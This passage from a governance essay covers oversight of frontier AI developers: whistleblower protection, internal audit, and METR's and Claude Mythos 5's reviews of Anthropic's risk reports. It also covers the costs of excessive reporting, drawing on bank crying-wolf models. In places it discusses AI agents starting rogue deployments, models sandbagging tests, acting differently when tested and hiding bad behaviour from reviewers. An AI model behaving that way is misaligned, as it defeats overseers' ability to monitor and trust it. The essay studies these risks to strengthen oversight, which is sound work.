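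Dismissals also need a separate check. Before a developer dismisses someone who has recently raised a safety concern, a director from outside management could review the evidence and confirm that the company would dismiss any other employee on the same evidence. The person should get the reasons in writing, with secrets removed if necessary. These steps would also protect the company, since the public would be more likely to believe it acted fairly.

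Public departures give a biased picture of how well these routes work, because people whose concerns the company resolves have little reason to resign or write open letters. AIWI wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, what share are anonymous, how often retaliation follows and how satisfied the reporters are. If OpenAI received 40 reports in each half of a year but the anonymous share rose from 20% to 70% after the dismissals, the steady total would hide that staff had become much more afraid to give their names.

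## Checking that internal reports are accurate

A board gets most of its information from the executives it is supposed to oversee. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed bioweapon classifiers among the company's safeguards while about 50,000 contractors were using its models without them. Directors could not have discovered this by reading the report, because finding it required someone to check whether the classifiers were running.

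### Three lines of responsibility

Many companies divide this work using the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model, which *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) describes. The teams that build and run the product are the first line, and they are responsible for the risks it creates. Specialists in areas such as security and compliance are the second line, and they help those teams and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors are the third line. They take no part in running the business and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee.

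For the bioweapon classifiers, the division might look like this:

| Line | Who | What they do about the classifiers | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The team that runs the contractor platform | Keep the classifiers on | Their managers |
| Second | Safeguards and risk specialists | Set the rule, track the number of flags, question exemptions | Senior executives |
| Third | Internal auditors | Test whether the classifiers ran, and whether the specialists would have noticed if they hadn't | The board |

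A chief risk officer tells the board how much risk the company is taking, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that assessment. Directors need both because most work part-time, and executives may say what they think the board wants to hear.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about models and interprets the policy, so the officer can't give the board independent assurance about either. Anthropic also has an Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to show how the company's alignment methods could fail. Even if its criticism is blunt, that team belongs to the second line if it answers to research executives.

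The EU's Code of Practice comes close to requiring a third line. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) makes a proposal about the Code's eighth commitment. Under that commitment, a company that signs the Code must make someone responsible for assurance about whether it manages systemic risk adequately, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The company can choose who does this work, such as its own auditors or an outside firm. If it chose the executive who runs its safety programme, the board would be hearing from someone judging their own work.

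### Was the procedure followed, and did the control work?

An auditor needs different evidence to answer each of these questions. In 2024 Anthropic completed a round of evaluations late, which broke its procedure but, in the company's judgement, barely affected safety. The opposite case, where procedures are in place but safety is poor, is more dangerous. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented its risks and its rules for handling incidents, but it left known vulnerabilities unpatched and attackers exploited them.

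Auditors also distinguish between a control's design and its operation. A rule that test environments must have no internet connection is well designed if following it would contain the model. An auditor can check whether the rule works in practice by trying to load a web page from inside a test environment. This takes a few minutes, and in the right environment it would have exposed the connection that let Anthropic's models break into real computers.

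Choosing the right cases to test matters as much as testing enough of them. Suppose contractors produce 1% of a company's traffic and the classifiers are off for all of it. A random sample of 60 exchanges has only a 45% chance of including one from a contractor (1 − 0.99^60). Testing one exchange from every route into the models would certainly reveal the gap if the list of routes was complete. Anthropic overlooked the contractor platforms in its February report, so an auditor who worked from the company's list would have missed them too. She should make her own list, for example from records of who holds a working access key.

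Outsiders often can't settle even procedural questions. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, alleges that Anthropic broke its policy by failing to publish an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview on time. The policy then in force appeared to require one within 30 days of some internal deployments, and Anthropic announced the model 42 days after internal use began. The post also argues that an earlier release to a few outside customers may have required the analysis immediately. An auditor could check whether Anthropic thought the model met the policy's conditions, and when it made that decision.

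Some of the best questions an auditor can ask are about who was responsible for monitoring. In a letter about Anthropic's hacking incidents, Rep. Casar's office asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. An internal auditor could have asked the same questions months before the incidents came to light.

### Setting up an internal audit team

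A developer first has to decide what its auditors will examine. Gomez and colleagues describe three possible subjects:

| Subject | What auditors might check | How quickly findings go out of date | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether a hacking test measures real ability; whether a classifier resists attack | Quickly | Needs scarce specialists and can hold up a release |
| The systems around it | Access controls, logs, monitoring, incident response | More slowly | Shows whether staff would notice a jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed |
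| Governance | Who can approve or stop a release; whether warnings reach the board | Slowest | Can look sound while the technical controls are failing |

Outside evaluators already test many models, so a new audit team would probably add most by starting with the systems around the models. Several of the failures Anthropic has disclosed were in those systems, including the disabled classifiers, the agent with no log and the test environment connected to the internet.

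Auditors' access limits what they can conclude. Policies and organisation charts show what a company intends, and its written procedures show whether a control is well designed. To learn whether the control works, auditors also need technical evidence, such as logs and test results, as well as interviews and incident records. The interviews and incident records show how staff get round a rule under pressure.

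The technical evidence is also the most dangerous to leak, especially if it includes a model's weights. Companies can reduce this danger by limiting access instead of refusing it. OpenAI, for example, gave the evaluation group Apollo Research access to the private reasoning of two models for a fixed time and at a limited rate. Auditors who can't see enough may, under professional standards, give "limited" rather than "reasonable" assurance, and they should explain to the board what they could not check.

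Staffing involves a similar trade-off. A company's own auditors know its systems and can review secrets without taking them outside the company, but the public may doubt that they are impartial. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it will know less about how the company works and may be reluctant to upset a client that also buys its consulting services. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists when necessary. Engineers who join the audit team should wait before auditing controls they helped to build.

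A developer can start with an imperfect way of checking its internal reports and improve it later. For example, the British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

The last choice is how often to audit. In most industries, auditors examine high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years. If training compute doubles every six months, as it has for notable AI systems since 2010, it quadruples between annual audits. Annual audits may still be enough for governance, which changes slowly.

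For urgent problems, auditors can do a narrower review in six to eight weeks. Even that is slow for a frontier developer. A six-week review that began on the day Mythos Preview entered internal use would have ended on the day Anthropic announced it. Only automated checks are fast enough to catch a control that fails between audits, but someone has to verify that those checks work.

Gomez and colleagues recommend that developers revise the audit plan at set times during the year. Revising the plan costs much less than doing more audits, and it keeps auditors from following outdated priorities late in the year.

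### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett expects auditors to be useful partly because evaluations can mislead the people who run them. A developer may never test for an important ability, a model might deliberately do badly on a test, or a laboratory result may not hold in real use. The staff who interpret the results often want to release the model. Auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests, try to predict later results from earlier ones, and sit in on the meetings where staff decide what a result means.

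Internal auditors could also give directors a source of information that executives don't control. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, reportedly because directors felt he had withheld information, but he soon returned and several directors had to resign. Schuett admits it is hard to tell whether internal audit would have changed anything.

An internal auditor could also receive complaints from staff, though this role is less common. Complaining to an auditor who reports to the board is safer than complaining to an executive, and because the auditor works for the company, employees can show her confidential evidence without taking it outside the company.

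Schuett also describes three limits. The first is that audits take up busy people's time and can delay decisions. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its risk assessment. Correcting them and repeating the work could have added weeks or months. He replies that rushing can be expensive too, because Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made factual errors in a public demonstration. But this is a weak example, because an audit of risk management might easily have missed those errors.

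Executives may also capture the auditors. Even when auditors formally report to the board, senior managers tend to find informal ways to influence them. Schuett proposes using outside auditors and testers as well. The board could also set the head of audit's pay and require its approval for any dismissal.

Finally, few people know both auditing and AI. Schuett suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing. Until enough people have both skills, a developer's audit team could check paperwork competently but fail to recognise a bad evaluation.

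Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Well-run companies may be more likely to invest in good auditors, so these studies don't show how much of the difference is due to the auditors. He found no comparable research on frontier developers. The main argument for internal audit is therefore that directors need someone to check what executives tell them. That argument seems strong even without such research.

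### When Anthropic must seek outside review

Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside check, and they answer different questions.

| | External review of a risk report | Procedural review |
|---|---|---|
| When | If the report covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks | About once a year |
| Question | Is the reasoning sound, and is the stated level of risk right? | Did the company follow its main procedures? |
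| Who does it | Experts who meet rules on independence, with the Trust's approval | A third party, with no further rules |
| What they see | The report with only legally necessary redactions | Not specified |
| Publication | A public report, though the Trust can ask for a private review | No commitment to publish |

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. This gives the company a lot of control over when it must have a review, especially while the evidence is so close to the threshold. The company has less control over the second condition. A report counts as significantly redacted if the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust thinks readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess its conclusions.

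The reasoning seems to be that outsiders can judge a nearly complete report for themselves. But even an unredacted February report would not have revealed the gap in the classifiers.

Reviewers must know how evaluations can mislead, for example because a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individuals involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals, and everyone above them in their organisation, also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works at Anthropic. Anthropic wants reviewers with reasons to be candid, so it rules out teams that depend entirely on continued business from AI companies like itself.

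The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments could arrive 37 days after the board sees the report, by which time the executives will usually have decided. Anthropic says it will try to have future reviews finished before the board and the Trust review the report.

Reviewers can't reveal confidential information, but they can publish their disagreements with the report, their opinion of the redactions and any concerns about how Anthropic treated them.

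As of the August report, the Trust had not used its power to request a review, according to thezvi, who thinks it should request one next time. Anthropic has voluntarily invited some reviews.

External reviewers assess the argument in a report, and procedural reviewers check that the company took the promised steps. Neither has to test whether a safeguard works, so a developer that relied on both would still need internal auditors, or someone like them, to send a test message through the contractors' platform.

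### What METR could verify in 2025

Anthropic (2025) tried out external review on a report about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. It asked its Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR for separate reviews. Both agreed with the report's risk rating but doubted some of its arguments and evidence.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes what its staff could check. They began on 20 August with an unredacted draft of the report and gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests.

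| Subject | How far METR could check it |
|---|---|
| Redactions | Compared the full and public versions, and found the redactions reasonable |
| Answers to the checklist | Interviewed one employee and noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but couldn't publish the answers |
| Growth in "effective compute", a measure of training power that allows for better algorithms | Received Anthropic's estimates but could not directly verify them |
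| Accuracy of the monitors | Saw Anthropic's evidence but did not run its own test |
| Complaints from staff | Had Anthropic's statement that it had received no relevant reports |

METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, which is a good way to catch a mistake or a misleading claim. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. If one employee in five knew that an answer was wrong, METR would miss the problem 80% of the time with one interview and about 11% of the time with ten (0.8^10), assuming that it chose people at random and they spoke freely.

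The review's most useful result came from a follow-up question. Anthropic first said that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer may well have been an honest mistake, but checking only that the company had filled in the form would not have revealed it.

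METR's first draft listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The published review lists three significant and nine minor problems, partly because Anthropic fixed some of the original ones. METR's main remaining objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals by something like instinct, without writing any reasoning that would reveal them. METR still thought this unlikely and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

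METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked the review before publication. Anthropic made no changes, and METR says the process did not affect its conclusions, but readers had to trust both organisations on these points.

Outside review can also lead to changes after a report is published. METR (2026) judged that a staff survey did not adequately support part of the February 2026 report. Anthropic then planned revisions, which METR also reviewed.

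### METR's review of four developers

In May 2026 METR published a broader assessment, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, along with private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, asked which private details it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

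METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to stop. It expected this to change substantially within months.

This assessment improved on the 2025 pilot in two ways. It examined companies during a fixed month, so unreleased models were also subject to review. The companies also had no right to approve the public report, although they saw a draft a week before publication.

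METR openly describes the influence the companies still had. Any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its private information. If six companies had started and the two with the worst results had left, the public would have seen a report on only the other four. Companies could also remove or anonymise details about themselves, and METR noted this publicly only when it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

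METR relies on good relations with developers and acknowledges that this affected some of its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions. It also avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies. An organisation with no financial interest in a developer can therefore still have a reason to avoid offending it. The remedy is to make access a legal duty, or at least a public promise that a company can't quietly withdraw.

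Even with better access, reviewers depend on the records a company keeps. In the 2025 pilot, METR said that Anthropic's claim to have found no worrying incidents would be more convincing if the company worked harder to collect and document them. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* now proposes analysing developers' internal incidents directly and asking whether training might be hiding signs of worse problems.

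### Claude's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's August 2026 report includes a review by one of the company's own models, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web.

Claude began by pointing out its conflict of interest. It found the text candid and largely faithful to the evidence, but made three criticisms:

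- One section was more reassuring than the full record justified.
- A system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about how well its models were aligned, although it could have published a less detailed account.

The review also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report anyway, saying that the first two would have been worth discussing in more detail if there had been more time.

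The reviewer's criticisms are more valuable than its praise because they are easier to check independently. An employee can look up whether the data system failed. But to accept that the report is "largely faithful", readers have to trust Claude's judgement about everything it read. The reviewing model, Mythos 5, comes from the same family of models whose safety the report assessed. If those models had learned to hide bad behaviour, which is the case where an accurate review matters most, Mythos 5 might have learned it too, and its approval would be least reliable.

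Claude could also examine only what someone had recorded, so it could not have found out from Slack what the agent with no log had been doing. Anthropic chose the model, the instructions and the sources, so a favourable result is weaker evidence than one from an outside reviewer who made those choices.

The short time is less of a problem for a model than for a person, because a model reads much faster. Knowing which records Claude opened would be more useful than knowing how long it took. A developer could publish a list of those records, with sensitive names removed, and have another company's model repeat the review. It could also put ten known errors into a draft and count how many Claude found. If Claude found only four, the board would know not to rely much on its approval.

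### What public ratings show about internal audit

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the nonprofit SaferAI, rated 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Risk governance was one of the four areas they assessed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on six subjects, including governance and accountability. It supplements public documents with a survey of the companies.

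Ratings like these can compare what developers promise and disclose, but developers disclose very little about internal audit. Schuett searched public information and found no sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit function. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that external or internal checks covered companies' governance, organisational controls or compliance with their own frameworks. Anthropic's current policy promises a regular internal review of how the company carries it out, but only in a single sentence that gives no dates and doesn't identify who does the review or who receives the results.

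A low rating for governance therefore doesn't prove that a company has no auditors. The company may use another name for them or consider their work confidential. Suppose half of all developers have an internal audit team. If 80% of those with a team mention it publicly, a company that doesn't mention one has a 17% chance of having one. If 20% mention it, the chance is 44%, which is close to the original 50%, so the omission is weak evidence. Nobody knows which disclosure rate is closer to the real one for frontier developers.

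Internal audit is standard at publicly listed companies, so Anthropic may describe its arrangements in more detail if it goes public. But auditors at listed companies have traditionally focused on finance, so an investor who reads that Anthropic has an internal audit team should still ask whether the team has tested safety measures such as bioweapon classifiers.

A developer could answer most of these questions without helping an attacker or a competitor. It could publish who its head of audit reports to, which areas the team examined and how many problems remain unfixed. For example, it could write, "Our auditors tested nine of our 14 main safety controls this year and found 11 problems, four of which are past their deadline for repair." That would be embarrassing, but much more informative than a promise to review the policy regularly.

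## Keeping the reporting burden from degrading the information

The people who write reports about a frontier model are often the people who test it, so requiring too many reports can take time away from testing and leave less to report. Anthropic met this problem in the first year of its safety policy, which required a full round of capability tests every three months. In October 2024, it wrote that its latest round had finished three days late and that the extra days had improved the tests. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

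According to Anthropic, the old schedule had also forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of more thorough testing and better methods. If a round takes six weeks, for example, a team has 28 weeks a year left to improve its tests when it runs a round every 13 weeks, and 40 when it runs one every 26 weeks.

Rushed tests also tend to make a model look safer than it is, because a tester who runs out of time to try better prompts or tools will usually record a lower score.

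### What replaced the six-month rule

Under the 2024 rule, Anthropic would assess a model fully if its effective compute had grown fourfold since the last full assessment, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. It measured those improvements in months because it had no way to measure their effect.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this rule with risk reports every three to six months, plus separate analyses of some individual models. In July it added a coverage date, so staff don't have to include very recent developments at short notice. The fixed dates now apply to the reports, and version 3.4 of the policy sets no interval for the tests behind them.

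Testing less often delays the discovery of anything that changes between rounds. If a new ability appears at a random time, the next round will begin on average about six and a half weeks later if rounds are three months apart, and 13 weeks later if they are six months apart. The delay is more serious when research speeds up, because if capabilities start to improve twice as fast, six months brings as much progress as a year used to.

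The fourfold trigger adjusted automatically to the pace of research. Anthropic's current policy uses ninefold growth in effective compute per year to illustrate ordinary progress. At that rate, fourfold growth takes 7.6 months (12 × log 4 / log 9), so the six-month limit would come first. If progress doubled, to 81-fold growth per year, fourfold growth would take 3.8 months, and the next tests would come before the six-month limit. The current policy requires more judgement, because Anthropic must decide that a model is "significantly" more capable or riskier before it has to publish an extra analysis.

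More frequent reports, such as quarterly ones, might well have repeated the February report's mistake and missed the eleven-month gap in bioweapon filters that The Next Web described. A daily test message would have caught the gap and taken almost no staff time. A company should therefore set its schedule for checking safeguards separately from its schedule for reporting on them.

### How burden damages information

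The reporting burden makes reports less useful through lost time and rushed tests. It also does so in ways that can be harder to notice, because the company may appear to be reporting more than ever.

| Cause | Effect on the information | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Reports take time from the work they describe | Staff have fewer new findings to report | Each report relies on the last one's tests |
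| Deadlines are too close | Weak tests make models look safer | Staff finish most tests in the last few days |
| Staff fear penalties for failing to report | Trivial reports hide serious ones | Filings rise, but few lead to action |
| Nobody can meet the requirement | Staff give false or copied answers | Every form is complete and on time |
| Readers have too much to read | Serious findings go unread | Readers ask for facts that they already have |

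Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold "buffer", or safety margin, between a tested model and one with dangerous abilities. Its staff could not properly meet this requirement. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the margin, and it admitted that its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence. It used rough predictions instead, disclosed this, and replaced the requirement with a more general one. A team more afraid of failing an audit could have reported a sixfold margin without establishing it.

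Requirements like this can also come from good intentions. For example, a company might tell a team lead to review all of her team's agent sessions every week. If there are 500 sessions and each takes ten minutes to review, she would need about 83 hours. She can admit that she hasn't done it, skim the sessions, or just tick the box saying she reviewed them. If her manager treats an empty box as a failure, she will probably tick it, and she may copy the whole form the following week.

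A better form would have fields for how many sessions she reviewed and how she chose them. She could then write, "I read 60 of the 500: the 40 with the most access and 20 at random." That review would take ten hours, and her answer would be much more informative than a tick.

Readers run out of time too. In Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the introduction starts on page 7 and the appendix on internal monitoring on page 76. A director who starts at the introduction and reads for an hour at two minutes a page will stop around page 37. The report has an executive summary that makes its main findings easy to reach, but any limitation of the monitoring that should affect her decision needs to be there too, because she may never see the appendix.

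### Takáts's model of crying wolf

Banks have dealt with excessive reporting for decades. In the United States, they must report suspected money laundering to the government. The government can fine a bank for missing a case but not for reporting an innocent customer. One bank even reported Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate.

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) presents a mathematical model of this problem. In the model, a bank can pay to check a transfer, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the transfer is criminal. It then decides whether to file a report. The government sees only whether the bank filed, and uses this to decide how hard to investigate. If the government discovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

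Suppose 100 of every 10,000 transfers are criminal and the signal is right 90% of the time. Checking will flag 90 criminal transfers and 990 innocent ones. If the bank reports only these, 8.3% of its reports concern real laundering, which helps investigators decide where to look. If it reports all 10,000, the figure falls to 1%, the rate investigators would have expected without any reports.

The fine determines which of these happens. Let m be the cost of checking a transfer, c the cost of filing a report, and X the fine multiplied by the chance that the government discovers unreported laundering. The bank will check transfers and report only the suspicious ones if two conditions hold:

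0.009X ≥ m + 0.108c

0.00112X ≤ c

The first condition makes checking worthwhile. Checking lets the bank catch criminal transfers that make up 0.9% of all transfers, but the bank has to pay to check every transfer and to report 10.8% of them. The second condition stops it from reporting transfers that look innocent, of which about one in 892 is criminal. If a check costs $1 and a report costs $100, X has to be between about $1,300 and $89,200. The bank won't check transfers if X is lower than that, and will report all of them if X is higher.

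In the model, reporting everything leads to no more prosecutions than reporting nothing, and it costs more. Takáts also concluded that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. Greater harm makes the government investigate harder, which raises the chance that it discovers a missed case. With a fine of $1 million and a 5% chance of discovery, X is $50,000, which is within the useful range. If the chance doubles to 10% and the fine stays the same, X rises to $100,000 and the bank starts reporting everything.

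Takáts proposed lower fines, a fine-free period for banks with a good record, and a fee for each report. The fee would make a bank consider how much attention its report takes away from other reports. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, so banks would still have a reason to be selective but would not pay more overall.

The model depends on reports being crude. A bank that could reliably state that one transaction was 40% likely to be criminal and another 0.1% could report every transaction without obscuring the most suspicious ones. Frontier developers can include this kind of detail in their reports, so they have a remedy other than sending fewer reports.

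### Whether banks really cry wolf

American figures fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it. The annual number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. During the later period, money-laundering prosecutions fell from their 1999 peak. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that receives the reports, complained that banks were filing defensively, whether or not the activity was suspicious.

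However, FinCEN itself did not impose fines for failures to report until 2002, three years after prosecutions peaked. Takáts cites other data in which money-laundering fines and restitution grew sixfold between 1996 and 2001, so fear of penalties could still have contributed. Prosecutors may also have had other priorities. Takáts presents his policy ideas as suggestions for debate.

Italian evidence is better because researchers could compare banks. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at banks that the authorities inspected in 2012 and 2013 with changes at banks they had not inspected. Inspected banks filed more reports afterwards, mainly when the authorities followed up with action, from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine.

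High-risk reports increased too, whereas crying wolf would have added mostly poor ones. The later version of the study, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024), also examined what investigators did with the reports and again found an increase in useful ones. It found some evidence that banks became better at screening as well as more diligent. Takáts's model leaves out this benefit of inspections because it treats a bank's skill as fixed.

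dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, reached a less favourable conclusion about Italy. They studied 2009 to 2012, after the country began asking banks to use more of their own judgement about which transactions were risky. They found that unnecessary reports probably increased and inferred that banks missed fewer criminal transfers. This inference relies on their theoretical model, since nobody can directly count the laundering that goes unnoticed.

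Both studies could be right, because Italian banks may have filed too many reports overall even if an inspection made a particular bank's reports more useful. Differences between countries also suggest that how a regulator applies pressure matters. In research cited by dalla Pellegrina and colleagues, a similar change led to fewer and better reports in the Netherlands, but to more and worse ones in the United States. Gara and colleagues say that Dutch authorities rely more on educating banks, and American authorities more on harsh penalties.

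### How far this applies to AI developers

California and New York penalise developers that fail to report a critical safety incident, but not those that report an incident that doesn't qualify. If a report costs $20,000 to prepare and a developer is sure it would be fined $1 million for failing to report a real incident, it will save money on average by reporting anything with more than a 2% chance of qualifying.

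The number of reports shouldn't overwhelm regulators for now. Even if ten developers each filed 20 reports a year, one full-time official could spend more than a working day on each. With so few companies, extra reports about near misses might be worth having.

Serious cases are more likely to get lost among false alarms inside the companies, where monitors can raise thousands of flags a week. If the engineer who maintains a monitor is blamed when it misses a serious case, but another team has to deal with the false alarms, she will set it to flag almost everything. A company can correct this by giving her team some of the work of reviewing flags, for example by having its members read a random sample of their own monitor's flags.

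The company should not apply the same idea to people who raise safety concerns. An employee who has to fill in a long form or take on some other burden before reporting a colleague may keep quiet, and companies receive far fewer such complaints than automatic flags.

### When more reports mean fewer findings

Reviewers who don't have time to read every report can miss serious ones. Suppose a company's reviewers can read 50 reports a week, about the number that Anthropic's specialists receive. In an ordinary week the company receives 60, of which six are serious. If the reviewers choose 50 at random, they will find five of the six on average.

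After an embarrassing miss, the company lowers the threshold for sending a report. Reviewers now receive 600 reports a week, of which eight are serious, two more than before. If they read 50 at random, they will find an average of only 0.67 serious cases a week (50/600 × 8), and in about half of all weeks they will find none.

Ranking the reports changes the result:

| Reports received | Serious reports | How reviewers choose 50 | Serious reports found, on average |
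|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | At random | 5 |
| 600 | 8 | At random | 0.67 |
| 600 | 8 | A ranking that puts half of the serious ones in the top 50 | 4 |
| 600 | 8 | A ranking that puts 90% of them in the top 50 | 7.2 |

A fair comparison would also rank the original 60 reports. Reviewers would leave only ten of those unread, so a good ranking would let them find nearly all six serious cases. Lowering the threshold therefore helps only if the ranking puts more than six of the eight serious reports (over 75%) in the top 50.

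That is a demanding standard. To meet it, the ranking has to score a random serious report above a random harmless one about 93% of the time, if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

Even a ranking that usually does this well may not help with the two additional cases. They fell below the old threshold, so they probably look less suspicious than the other six. A ranking based on the same evidence will put them near the bottom again, and reviewers will read much the same reports as before. The company needs a ranking that uses new information. For example, if the first monitor receives only what a model wrote, a second could also receive the model's instructions and permissions.

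### What aid agencies can teach AI developers

Frequent reporting can also change how people do their work. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Frequent Reporting of Quantitative Accountability Measures Can Undermine Bureaucratic Performance* summarises Dan Honig's research on foreign aid. Honig combined case studies with a database of over 14,000 aid projects from a 40-year period, and compared agencies that supervised their staff closely with those that gave them more freedom.

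Agencies generally achieved better results when they had more freedom. The advantage was greater in fragile states and for projects whose results were hard to measure. Tight control worked better for simpler tasks, such as building a road or delivering medicine.

One of Honig's examples is training at the US Agency for International Development, which counted the people who attended its courses and reported the total to Congress. This gave staff a reason to fill seats, even with people who were wrong for the course or wouldn't use what they learned. Campbell's law predicts this kind of distortion. Honig adds that frequent targets also make staff too cautious, because staff try to avoid any visible mistake.

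His summary doesn't give the size of the effect, and agencies with more freedom may also have had better staff or easier relations with their governments. Still, the distinction between tasks is useful for a frontier developer. Checking that a classifier is running is like delivering medicine, so frequent numerical reports make sense. Looking for unknown kinds of misbehaviour is more like working in a fragile state. A researcher who had to report the number of risks identified each week would probably look for small ones that are easy to find.

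The comparison is limited because an aid agency usually has little to gain from hiding a failed project for long, whereas a developer may earn a lot of money by releasing a model before anyone finds its faults. Researchers who look for unknown risks can work with fewer targets, but someone outside their team should still be able to read their records and ask what they have found. Honig's suggestions of qualitative reviews and reporting periods that suit the task would both fit this work.

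### Reducing the burden safely

Most ways of reducing the burden can also hide problems, so each needs a safeguard:

| Remedy | How it could hide a problem | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Make a report's depth proportional to the risk | The team understates the risk to justify a short report | Someone outside the team chooses the depth |
| Report when something important changes | Many small changes never trigger a report | Set a latest date for the next report |
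| Reuse valid tests | The model, its tools or its access has changed since the test | State the date, the model snapshot and why the result still applies |
| Use one body of evidence for several laws | One mistake reaches every regulator | Check shared facts twice and correct every report together |
| Remove items that nobody uses | An item matters only in a rare emergency | Keep the underlying records and review the removal after a year |

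Delaney and colleagues describe how the depth of reports could vary. After a big jump in capability, the report should cover resource-intensive work such as test attacks on the safeguards and trials of how much the model helps people do dangerous things. A routine quarterly report could mostly update figures that the company already collects, such as security incidents and the number of people with access. If several similar models are in use, the company can report on the riskiest one and explain why the same argument covers the others.

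Reusing a test result also differs from copying an old answer without checking that it still applies. An entry marked "unchanged" could mean that someone checked yesterday or that nobody has looked since March. The company could require every reused result to carry the date of the test and the date someone last confirmed that the result still applied. The second date takes a few minutes to produce and prevents a stale result from looking new.

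Deciding which items to remove is harder. An item that has changed no decision in eight reports may still have as much as a 31% chance of changing the next one (the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/8)). Like a fire alarm that has never rung, it can be useful without having changed a decision. A better test is to ask the reader what answer would make her act. If she can't think of one, the company can probably drop the item.

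American bank regulation has moved in this direction. In October 2025, FinCEN (2025) published guidance confirming that banks don't have to review a customer again after each report to see whether the suspicious activity has continued. The guidance is part of a wider Treasury effort to "de-prioritize low-value activity", and the regulator of US credit unions also published it (NCUA, 2025).

The guidance also confirms that banks need not document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), according to America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN Issues Frequently Asked Questions to Clarify SAR Requirements*. A frontier developer should be careful about copying this, because it needs a record of the warnings its reviewers dismiss. One line with a name, a date and a reason would be enough for most dismissals.

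### What AI drafting can and can't save

A language model can gather test results, fill in tables and turn one set of facts into reports for several regulators. This could save a lot of writing, but the company still has to decide whether the evidence is good and what to do about it.

For example, a report might take 20 hours to write and 10 hours to judge. If AI cuts the writing to 2 hours but someone needs 3 more hours to check the draft against the records, the total only halves, from 30 hours to 15, even though writing is ten times as fast. If managers see only the faster writing and ask for three times as many reports, the total rises to 45 hours, and the experts will either fall behind or approve drafts they haven't properly checked.

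Cheaper reports can also lead to crying wolf, as Takáts warned in 2006. In the example with the 10,000 transfers, the bank stays selective as long as X is below $89,200. If AI cuts the cost of filing from $100 to $10, the limit falls to $8,920. A bank facing an X of $20,000 would then switch from reporting only suspicious transfers to reporting all of them. If filing cost 10 cents and checking still cost $1, no fine would make the bank both check transfers and report selectively.

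AI also makes it easy to produce a long report that reads well and contains little information. A company could limit the main text to five pages and have the AI link every factual claim to a record. A named person should write the conclusion herself and describe the evidence that would change her mind. If she can't do this without the AI's draft, she probably doesn't know the evidence well enough to approve the report.

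### Measuring the burden

To reduce the reporting burden, a company has to know where it falls. A few measures are enough, and collecting more would add to the burden.

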